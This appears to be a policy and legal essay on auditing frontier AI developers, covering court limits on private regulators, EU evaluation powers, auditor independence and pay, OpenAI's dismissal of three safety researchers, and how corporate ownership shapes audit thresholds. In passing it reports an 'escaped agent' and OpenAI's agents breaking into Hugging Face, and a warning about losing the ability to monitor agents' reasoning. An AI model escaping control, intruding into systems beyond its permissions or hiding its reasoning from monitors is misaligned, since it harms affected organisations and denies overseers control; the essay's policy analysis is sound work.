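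Recent litigation over horse racing shows how courts might limit the enforcement powers of private regulators. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write and enforce safety and anti-doping rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Appeals courts disagreed on whether this was constitutional. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit objected that the authority could investigate, search and punish people before the FTC had any say, while the Sixth and Eighth Circuits thought the FTC had enough control. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case, it had approved a private company's role in running a telecommunications fund because the company made projections and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made the decisions.

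FINRA, the brokerage industry's private regulator, faced a similar problem in November 2024, when a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped it from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the decision. The court let the rest of FINRA's case against the firm continue, so the timing of the SEC's review mattered.

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs appear to pass this test because they would report and recommend under a federal licence. However, the bill leaves the rules on mandatory corrective action to the Under Secretary, and those rules could fail it. If they made every recommendation binding automatically, a private organisation would in effect be giving orders. An official should have to review a disputed recommendation before it becomes binding. The same applies to any law that bars releasing a model without an auditor's certificate.

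This doctrine limits Congress. Illinois would instead have to comply with its own constitution and the general guarantee of due process. A developer would have little basis for a challenge on those grounds, because the state's auditors only write reports.

### State laws that reach developers elsewhere

Most frontier developers train their models outside Illinois, and a model used internally in San Francisco may have no connection with the state. A developer could argue that Illinois is regulating commerce in California. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to tightly confined sows, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with strong effects elsewhere. A majority also dismissed the claim that the burden on interstate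 trade outweighed the local benefits, though its members disagreed on why.

*Ross* still leaves the developer an argument, because California was setting terms for pork sold in California, whereas an Illinois auditor would also review a developer's internal use of models that nobody in Illinois can buy. Illinois would answer that an escaped agent can break into a hospital in Chicago as easily as one in Oakland. The state would probably win against a company that sells there, but would have much more difficulty with one that does not. In the climate litigation, the court dismissed the out-of-state argument early on, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law*.

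The federal government might bring such a case through the Justice Department task force that Executive Order 14365 called for in December 2025. According to a memo seen by CBS News and reported in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force intends to challenge state laws on grounds of interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or any other illegality. The order alone can't displace a state law, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can.

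The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. Its best-known AI case concerned a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued over the law in April, and National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* reports that the department joined two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination to promote diversity. Colorado had repealed those rules by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

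That argument is useless against an audit of bioweapons safeguards. xAI's own complaint, that Colorado would force it to retrain Grok and change what the model says, doesn't fit an audit well either, because testing Grok doesn't change its answers. A suit against Illinois would need either the interstate commerce argument, which *Ross* weakened, or a federal rule that conflicts with the audit, and no such rule is in force. The department could still sue to pressure a state, but I expect it would lose unless Congress first passes a preemption clause.

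### Limits on the European Commission

A developer has less power to delay a demand from the European Commission than one from US authorities. In the United States, it can usually have a court review a demand before it is penalized for refusing. In the EU, it has two months to challenge a binding decision before the General Court, but the decision stays in force in the meantime. To have it suspended, the developer must show a plausible case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. The inconvenience of an evaluation wouldn't be enough, though the irreversible exposure of a secret might.

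The AI Office sent "simple requests" in August. In competition law, a company can't ask the court to annul a simple request, because it creates no duty to answer. If the Commission maintains that its AI requests are binding, it will have trouble arguing that nobody can challenge them.

The main ground for a challenge would be proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, and the Commission must choose the least burdensome option that would work equally well. An order to copy the weights to Brussels is hard to justify if evaluators can run every necessary test on the developer's servers, but much easier if the developer could watch and interfere with those tests.

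The Commission must also give adequate reasons for demanding information. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand because the Commission's reasons were still too vague several years into its investigation. A broad request can be lawful if the reasons are good. In 2023, Facebook lost its challenge to a demand for documents containing phrases such as "not good for us". By then, the Commission had agreed to examine sensitive personal documents in a protected data room. A similar procedure would suit the chat logs in which employees discuss an escaped agent.

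Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and their outside experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer can therefore demand good security, but can't withhold a file just because it is secret.

Under *Orkem* (1989), the Commission can demand facts and documents but can't make a company admit an infringement. For example, it can ask what the agent did on 11 July, but not why the developer broke Article 55. EU courts also protect a company's communications with its lawyers made for its defence, but in competition cases this covers only independent lawyers qualified in Europe. If judges apply that rule to the AI Act, as seems likely, the Commission could read advice from a developer's in-house counsel, and perhaps from its law firm in San Francisco.

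American privilege is wider and covers in-house lawyers, but it does not protect every technical report. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, the bank's law firm commissioned a report from a security company. A judge ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit. An AI developer that has its lawyers commission every incident review may also have to hand those reviews over.

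A developer has the right to be heard before the Commission orders a recall or imposes a fine. In competition cases, companies have no such right before a demand for information, and the same is probably true for developers before an evaluation. If the Commission skips a required hearing, the court can annul its decision, provided the developer's response might have changed the outcome.

### Which designs would survive in the United States

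The table gives predictions for eight designs, assuming the law has a clear purpose, such as preventing mass-casualty attacks, and treats developers from every state alike.

| Design | Hardest objection | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| An agency demands existing test results and incident logs, and the developer can object before any penalty | The demand is too vague | Very likely survives |
| A private auditor checks annually whether the developer follows its framework, under a duty of confidentiality | The developer may lose trade secrets | Very likely survives |
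| Inspectors test models on site under a neutral schedule, with a warrant if the developer refuses | The test is an unreasonable search | Likely survives |
| A licensed IVO judges whether safeguards are adequate, and an official reviews its findings before they bind anyone | A private body holds public power | Likely survives |
| The developer must publish its own forecast of catastrophic risk | The forecast is compelled opinion | Uncertain, and weakest in the Ninth Circuit |
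| Inspectors enter without a warrant and the developer pays for refusing at the door | The developer had no chance to object | Likely fails, unless courts treat frontier AI as closely regulated |
| A private auditor can block a release under federal law without any official's review | A private body holds public power | Likely fails |
| The government publishes weights or source code | The government has taken property | The government would probably owe a great deal of money |

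The Illinois audit is close to the second design. Before Illinois enacted SB 315, the law firm Akerman called it "intentionally modest". That modesty should help it in court, because it requires little that a company could call a search or a taking. The FRONTIER Act's assessments require more but would probably still survive a court challenge, because a federal official oversees the IVOs.

Legislators should put the risk forecast and the audit in separate clauses and state that each can remain in force if a court strikes down the other. California's emissions law has a severability clause, but the trial court must still decide whether the valid parts can remain in force on their own. If it decides they can't, companies could avoid filing even the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit let stand.

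## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An audit law that survives every court challenge can still achieve little if auditors lose money by finding faults. Legislators have four main options. They can let the developer choose and pay its auditor, require it to choose from a list of licensed auditors, have the regulator assign an auditor at the developer's expense, or send government examiners.

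### The developer picks and pays

Illinois's SB 315 requires the auditor to be an independent and competent third party, but the developer selects the auditor and negotiates the fee, and the auditor needs no licence.

An auditor in this position has some reason to be strict, because a report from a firm with a reputation for leniency is worth little. But the client sees every harsh finding before deciding whether to renew the contract, and the public may never hear of a fault the auditor let pass. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who worked on the state's two auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Evaluators who charge nothing have the same worry, since they can't do their work without access.

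Financial auditing shows the risk of letting a company's managers choose and pay its auditor. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay for their audits, but independent directors, rather than managers, now choose the auditor. The Act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients, and required the partner in charge of a company's audit to hand it over to another partner after five years.

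The same Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. Its inspectors review individual audits to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. They inspect the largest firms every year. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. A levy on listed companies provides most of the board's funding.

There is decent evidence that these inspections help. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors who faced PCAOB inspection with auditors in countries whose governments refused to allow it. The auditors who faced inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive.

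Inspections haven't fixed everything. In 2024 the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed, though it deliberately picks risky ones. The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to review, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Illinois has no body like the PCAOB for AI auditors, so a developer there could hire a lenient firm and nobody would be responsible for redoing its work.

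### The developer picks from a licensed list

Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to choose a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competing IVOs would improve their methods faster than a legislature could rewrite its rules. It also argues that the government could revoke the licence of any IVO whose work fails in practice. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which accepts no corporate donations.

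However, the IVOs would compete for developers' business, and New York's vehicle emissions tests are a discouraging precedent. The state licenses garages to do the tests, and drivers choose among them. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, which suggests that some competed by being lenient. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, sees a similar danger in bond ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

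Licensing only helps prevent leniency if the regulator discovers the leniency and is prepared to act on it. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO could approve weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong. The regulator might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed. In 2005, after Andersen's collapse had left four large accounting firms, American prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial, reportedly in part because they feared losing another firm.

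The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments could help. Section 5(h) of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the official demand a report from "a licensed IVO", and the wording doesn't limit this to the one the developer hired. A second IVO could therefore repeat the first one's work, and the first would have to bear that in mind. The bill should state explicitly that the Under Secretary can use a different IVO, and specify who pays.

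### The regulator assigns and the developer pays

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly divide 473 factories into two groups.

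The 240 factories in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The other 233 received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both groups also reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't just a result of the experiment attracting more honest people.

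Emissions from factories in the treated group then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assignment, payment or repeat measurements mattered most. Auditing a frontier developer is also harder than measuring a chimney's emissions. A second auditor can ask a stored copy of the model the same pathogen questions and compare the scores, but it is harder to repeat a judgment about whether the head of safety really has the power to delay a launch. Random assignment also does little to make audits independent if only three auditors are competent and two of them have conflicts of interest.

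Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then struggle to persuade the company to make deeper changes. This might be even harder for an auditor that the developer didn't choose. But the same objection applies to Illinois, where the law also requires developers to be audited and they can look for the auditor who asks the least.

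### The regulator uses its own staff

A government examiner doesn't need the developer as a client, but may still want a job there later or may not want to admit that an earlier examination missed something. The regulator may also want a local industry to prosper.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so the banks couldn't choose which supervisor came. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often. Public employment evidently doesn't guarantee a strict examination, and a government that relies on an AI developer for defence work or tax revenue might be similarly lenient.

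For compliance audits, the most promising design is probably for the regulator to assign a private auditor for a fixed term, perhaps three years, and for government staff to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. This uses the main features of the Gujarat experiment and needs fewer government specialists than having them examine every developer themselves.

### Independence rules

California's AB 1405 has the broadest independence rule of the American laws and bills. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not do an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity". It may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration.

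AB 1405 applies only to audits required for compliance with state law, which probably excludes most of the voluntary assessments at OpenAI. Auditors must register from 1 January 2029. (Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry.) The independent verification organizations (IVOs) that California designates under SB 813 must report each year on any funding relevant to their independence.

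For the annual compliance audit, section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer also can't make the fee depend on the result. The report must list the people involved in the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts and funding for IVOs, and check each IVO's independence before licensing it. A federal official could therefore reject an IVO for a conflict that section 4(c) doesn't mention, such as relying on one client for most of its income. An IVO's subcontractors would have the same obligations, so it couldn't pass the most sensitive test to a consultancy the developer favours.

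The European Union is working on a scoring system instead. On 21 October 2026 the AI Office published the results of a July workshop with evaluation experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says an evaluator should have relevant expertise and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Workshop participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The AI Office called its own views provisional.

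Scoring evaluators on expertise and independence allows more nuance than banning those with a conflict of interest. An evaluator with unmatched knowledge of bioweapons might be worth using despite a small conflict. But a single total could let great expertise outweigh a serious lack of independence, so the AI Office should require a minimum score for both.

### Few evaluators and several kinds of money

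Very few organisations can currently assess a frontier developer in depth. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's other three assessors are small specialist groups. These assessors have different sources of income, each with its own problems.

METR relies on donations and has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. Donations avoid the most obvious conflict of interest but may create another, because some large donors to AI safety have also invested in developers. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first big investment round. Transluce, also a nonprofit, takes no fee for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the devices and workspace. OpenAI may also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, which gives it a say in whether its own assessors are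 independent.

Apollo Research offers a monitoring product, Watcher, which might appeal to the kind of company it evaluates. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a commercial company, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but few organisations would find it easy to criticise a potential buyer that could pay so much.

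OpenAI has also written many of the rules for its own assessors. In September it published seven principles, which include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is reasonable if a finding would help hackers, but a regulator would be a better judge than OpenAI of how long it should last.

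An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still be useful. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report and then received better access from Anthropic. After six days at OpenAI, METR wrote that, apart from the cases it noted, the company had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions (beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. METR's statement suggests that the limits on time and scope were a bigger problem than redaction.

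Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A compulsory levy would work better than voluntary contributions, which a developer could stop if it disliked a report. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for evaluators to have full editorial control, and for several groups to receive the same access as a company's own safety staff. Any group that stayed quiet about a fault would then risk embarrassment if another found it.

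### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three employees OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. They published an open letter on 8 October 2026, about a week after they were dismissed.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

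Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The letter stated that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

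OpenAI maintains that all three fired safety researchers mishandled sensitive information. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company cited a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that the firings were about raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also claimed that the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

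OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Korbak feared the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

A law could prevent some of these disputes by authorising employees to give a statutory auditor anything relevant to the audit, and by requiring the auditor to keep it secret. OpenAI could still dismiss someone for reading an executive's email without permission, but it couldn't treat a frank conversation with the auditor as a leak. Employees, who are an auditor's best source, would no longer have to guess what the company allowed them to share.

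### When one client can sink an auditor

Suppose a specialist auditor has annual costs of $10 million, mostly salaries, and revenue of $11 million. Developer A pays it $5 million, developer B $3 million, developer C $2 million and developer D $1 million. The auditor finds that A skipped a bioweapons test. It thinks reporting this would raise its chance of losing A's contract from 10% to 30%.

The extra 20 percentage points cost the auditor an expected $1 million in revenue (0.2 × $5 million), which is its entire annual profit. If A left, the auditor would have $6 million in revenue and $10 million in costs. Its $2 million in savings would run out in six months unless it dismissed staff. The auditor's managers can work this out themselves, so nobody at A has to threaten them.

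Now suppose A and C belong to the same integrated group. The group provides $7 million, or 64% of the auditor's revenue, and the auditor's expected loss from reporting honestly rises to $1.4 million if both contracts are at risk. The auditor may also rent its computing from the group's cloud business. The group could then raise the auditor's costs and cut its income, and an interruption to the cloud service during a large test could ruin the work. If the regulator had assigned the auditor to both developers for a fixed term, reporting the skipped test would not affect either contract.

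The international ethics code for accountants limits this kind of dependence by requiring extra safeguards when a listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven developers large enough to need an expensive audit. A strict cap could therefore disqualify specialist auditors and favour the largest accounting firms, which have thousands of other clients.

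Andersen would not have exceeded such a cap either. Enron's fees were less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but they mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the account. Regulators should look at what the responsible partner and office, as well as the whole firm, stand to lose.

Section 4(c) doesn't define "financial interest", but ordinary fees presumably don't count, because the clause allows them. The table gives the most likely reading of that clause and of AB 1405's test of impaired objectivity.

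| Relationship | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns shares in the auditor | Barred | Very likely barred |
| The developer's sister company owns shares in the auditor | Unclear, because the clause mentions only the developer and the auditor | Very likely barred |
| The developer provides half the auditor's revenue | Allowed | Arguable |
| The auditor rents computing from the developer's group | Probably allowed | Arguable |
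| The auditor also sells the developer advice | Probably allowed | Barred if the auditor reviews its own advice, otherwise arguable |
| The developer is negotiating to buy the auditor | Probably allowed until the developer acquires a stake | Likely barred |
| A major donor to the auditor owns shares in the developer | Probably allowed | Arguable |
| The auditor's staff hope to work for the developer | Allowed, but the report must disclose staff conflicts | Arguable |

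A ban on shareholdings thus misses most of the ways a large group could influence an auditor. AB 1405 covers more of them, but the auditor is the first to judge its own objectivity and has a strong incentive to be lenient. Congress could improve section 4(c) by extending it to affiliates, banning consulting for audit clients and requiring auditors to publish the share of revenue they receive from each group. It could also require auditors to use computing from an unrelated supplier or the government for any work they don't have to do on the developer's own machines.

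### Who pays when the auditor is wrong

The prospect of a lawsuit can make an auditor more careful, but courts have long worried about exposing auditors to too much liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue a company's accountants for mere negligence, because a careless mistake could expose them to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. The victims of an AI catastrophe would be in a similar position to the lender, since they would have no contract with the auditor.

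The FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs goes much further than *Ultramares*. The only exception is for wilful misconduct, and even then an injured person's claim would fail if the IVO had acted consistently with its legal obligations and federal guidance. The claimant also couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until the judge had considered a motion to dismiss, although those documents might be the only proof of misconduct. Compliance auditors under section 4 would not have this immunity and would remain liable under ordinary law.

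A cap would protect IVOs without removing nearly all of their liability. Under German law, for example, the auditor of a listed company owes that company at most €16 million for ordinary negligence, with no limit for gross negligence or intent. An IVO could insure itself against a claim of that size, and the insurer would have its own reason to check the quality of the IVO's work.

California's SB 813 also gives audited companies some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq notes that the phrase's exact meaning is unclear, but that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor.

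This gives developers a reason to commission audits that California doesn't require. It may also tempt them to look for a flattering audit. But AB 1405 requires the report to describe how to fix any deficiencies, and the auditor must keep the report for at least ten years. An injured person's lawyer might obtain it and show that the company ignored the auditor's advice. Courts should therefore give a company little credit for having had an audit unless it can show that the auditor was independent and that the company fixed the problems the auditor found.

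## When one owner controls chips, cloud, model and product

Ownership of the chips and data centres determines whether anyone besides the developer has records of a training run. Without outside records, even an auditor with no conflicts of interest may have nothing to check the developer's records against. Ownership also helps determine which laboratories an audit law covers and, in Europe, which regulator supervises their products.

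### Who owns what in late 2026

Google comes closest to owning the whole AI supply chain. It designs its own AI chips, runs one of the largest cloud services, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine, phones and office software. But TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the chips. Google also rents the chips to Anthropic, a competing developer in which it holds shares.

SpaceX put together a similar group in 2026. It bought xAI, which develops the Grok models and runs some of the world's largest AI data centres, and then Cursor, a code editor. SpaceX still depends on Nvidia for most of its AI chips. Cursor had relied heavily on other companies' models. In August OpenAI announced it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after the purchase, and proposed 12 November as the date.

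Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, though its own models are not among the strongest. According to The Next Web, Nvidia confirmed in September that it was paying $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

No company controls the whole industry. Integration within a group is also different from market share. A group that owned every layer but served only 10% of customers in each would be fully integrated and dominant nowhere, while Nvidia has an enormous share of one layer. Integration matters to an auditor because it puts all the records of a model's development under one management. (A large market share can bring a company under competition law, which has audit powers of its own.)

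### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

Amazon and Microsoft also have chips, clouds and products, but the strongest models they sell come from developers they only partly own. The most detailed official account of these relationships is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In January 2024 the agency used its section 6(b) power to question Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and all three also built their own AI models, as the FTC noted when it released the study.

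*FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025) reports that FTC staff found the cloud companies had, to varying degrees, "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" over their partners. The cloud companies could also see much of their partners' private information, including data about models, development methods, confidential chip designs, and customer and revenue numbers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*.

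The study did not find that anyone had broken the law. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) considered the study's significance uncertain after the change of administration. The three partnerships in the study also no longer represent the industry well. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon, long Anthropic's main cloud partner, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Court papers from early 2025 put Google's share of Anthropic at 14%, without voting rights. These percentages have probably changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since sold many new shares.

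### Control "through an intermediary"

Audit laws often count a developer's affiliates toward its size. Otherwise, a rich corporate group could avoid an audit by keeping its laboratory in a small subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this, but its definition of an affiliate is badly drafted.

Section 2 of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an affiliate as an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled by another entity "through such intermediary", or is under common control with it in the same way. American securities rules use a broader formula, which covers control "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". The bill's drafters seem to have accidentally left out direct control.

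If a parent company directly owns all the shares of a laboratory, there is no intermediary, so on a literal reading the two are not affiliates. Putting an empty holding company between them would make them affiliates, although nothing about the business would have changed. Sister companies are a harder case. A court could treat their shared parent as the intermediary, and would then count the sister's revenue but not the parent's.

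A court would probably count a direct parent, because the omission looks unintended and judges try to avoid absurd results. The summary from Lori Trahan's office describes the thresholds as "measured with affiliates" and doesn't suggest that directly owned companies are exempt. But the laboratory could argue that a judge shouldn't impose penalties of $1 million a day using words that Congress left out, and that argument might delay its first audit by a year. The Under Secretary probably couldn't fix the definition by regulation, because section 3 lists the subjects open to rulemaking and the definition isn't one of them.

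California's SB 53 has wording that would easily fix this. In the copy published by Counsel Stack, it counts anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the company in question. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill anyway, so they could copy that wording.

#### Minority investors

A company can own shares in a laboratory without controlling it. Section 2 doesn't define "control", but lawyers usually take it to mean the power to direct a company's management through votes, a contract or other means. Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic would not give Google that power. Microsoft probably doesn't control OpenAI either, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board.

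An investor's contract rights could affect whether a smaller laboratory exceeds the bill's thresholds, because an investor with enough control would count as an affiliate. OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough to exceed them without any affiliates. A right to be consulted about chip purchases falls far short of control. An investor that could veto the training budget and was also the only supplier of computing would be much closer to it. The FTC's study shows that such rights deserve a careful look, though its staff used "control" loosely and weren't applying this test.

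The bill would at least tell public officials who some of the owners are. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model. If the developer, or its ultimate parent, is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If it is publicly traded, the statement must name only owners of at least 50%. A cloud company with 14% of a laboratory would therefore no longer be named once the laboratory listed its shares. Securities law requires separate reports from holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares, but not from holders of non-voting shares. The bill should apply the 5% threshold to every developer. It should also require the names of sister companies and main computing suppliers, which the statement now omits.

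### A small laboratory, alone and inside a group

A hypothetical laboratory has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months, it has earned $80 million in revenue and spent $700 million on AI development. A technology group with $900 billion in revenue and $60 billion in AI spending over the same period then buys a stake in it. To count as large under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

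| Laboratory's position | Revenue counted | AI spending counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $80 million | $700 million | Neither tier, because spending is too low |
| The group holds a minority stake without control | $80 million | $700 million | Neither tier |
| The group owns it directly, on the literal reading | $80 million | $700 million | Neither tier |
| The group owns it through a holding company | About $900 billion | About $60.7 billion | Very large |

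So the same laboratory, with the same model, could need both an annual compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed organization, or neither. In every row it would still have to publish a report on each new frontier model it releases and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents. The group in the last row, with $900 billion in revenue, can easily pay for an audit and can put the model in front of hundreds of millions of people within a week, although the model itself is no more dangerous than in the other rows.

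The literal reading would also let a group set its own spending figure through the prices it charges internally. Suppose $500 million of the laboratory's $700 million went to a cloud company in the same group, for services that would have cost $900 million from an outside supplier. At the outside price, the laboratory would have spent $1.1 billion, enough to make it a large developer. These internal prices hardly matter if the law counts everything the group spends.

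The bill tests a developer's size on the first day of each month. If the group bought the laboratory through a holding company on 10 March, the laboratory would count as very large from 1 April. If the scheme's introductory period had ended, the laboratory would then have 90 days, until 30 June, to hire an assessor.

The Illinois audit requirement depends only on revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year. An independent laboratory with revenue of $80 million over three years would be far below it, but the same laboratory inside the group would have to undergo an audit from January 2028.

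### One European regulator for model and product

In Europe, ownership also affects who supervises. The AI Office supervises the models, but national authorities supervise most of the products built on them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to put some of those products under the AI Office. The change has been in force since 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

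Article 75 gives the AI Office sole responsibility for two kinds of AI system:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same provider developed both, or if the two providers belong to the "same undertaking";
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The rule on common ownership has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI systems in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and for systems used in critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and the courts.

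The final text of the AI Act uses "same undertaking" instead of Parliament's preferred "group of undertakings", which data protection law defines as a controlling company and the companies it controls. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can contain several companies, and courts presume that a parent with all or nearly all of a subsidiary's shares directs it. If judges apply that meaning to the AI Act, a wholly owned laboratory and its sister companies will count as one undertaking, which normally will not include a minority investor.

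SpaceX's purchase of Cursor can change which regulator supervises Cursor's coding assistant in Europe. The AI Office supervises the assistant if it runs on Grok, because SpaceX owns both Cursor and Grok, but a national authority does if it runs on Anthropic's Claude. Supervision of Microsoft's products is also awkwardly split. An assistant in Word that uses an OpenAI model would normally fall to a national authority, while the assistant in Bing falls to the AI Office because Bing is a very large search engine.

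This arrangement gives the regulator more power over an integrated group. The AI Office can order a company to open a product and explain it, and can appoint outside auditors to help. During an inspection, it can seal rooms and records at the company's European premises. If it finds a breach, it can charge the company the full cost of the investigation. The Office may use the information only to enforce the AI Act, but the Act also covers models, so it could very probably use evidence from a product inspection in a case about the underlying model.

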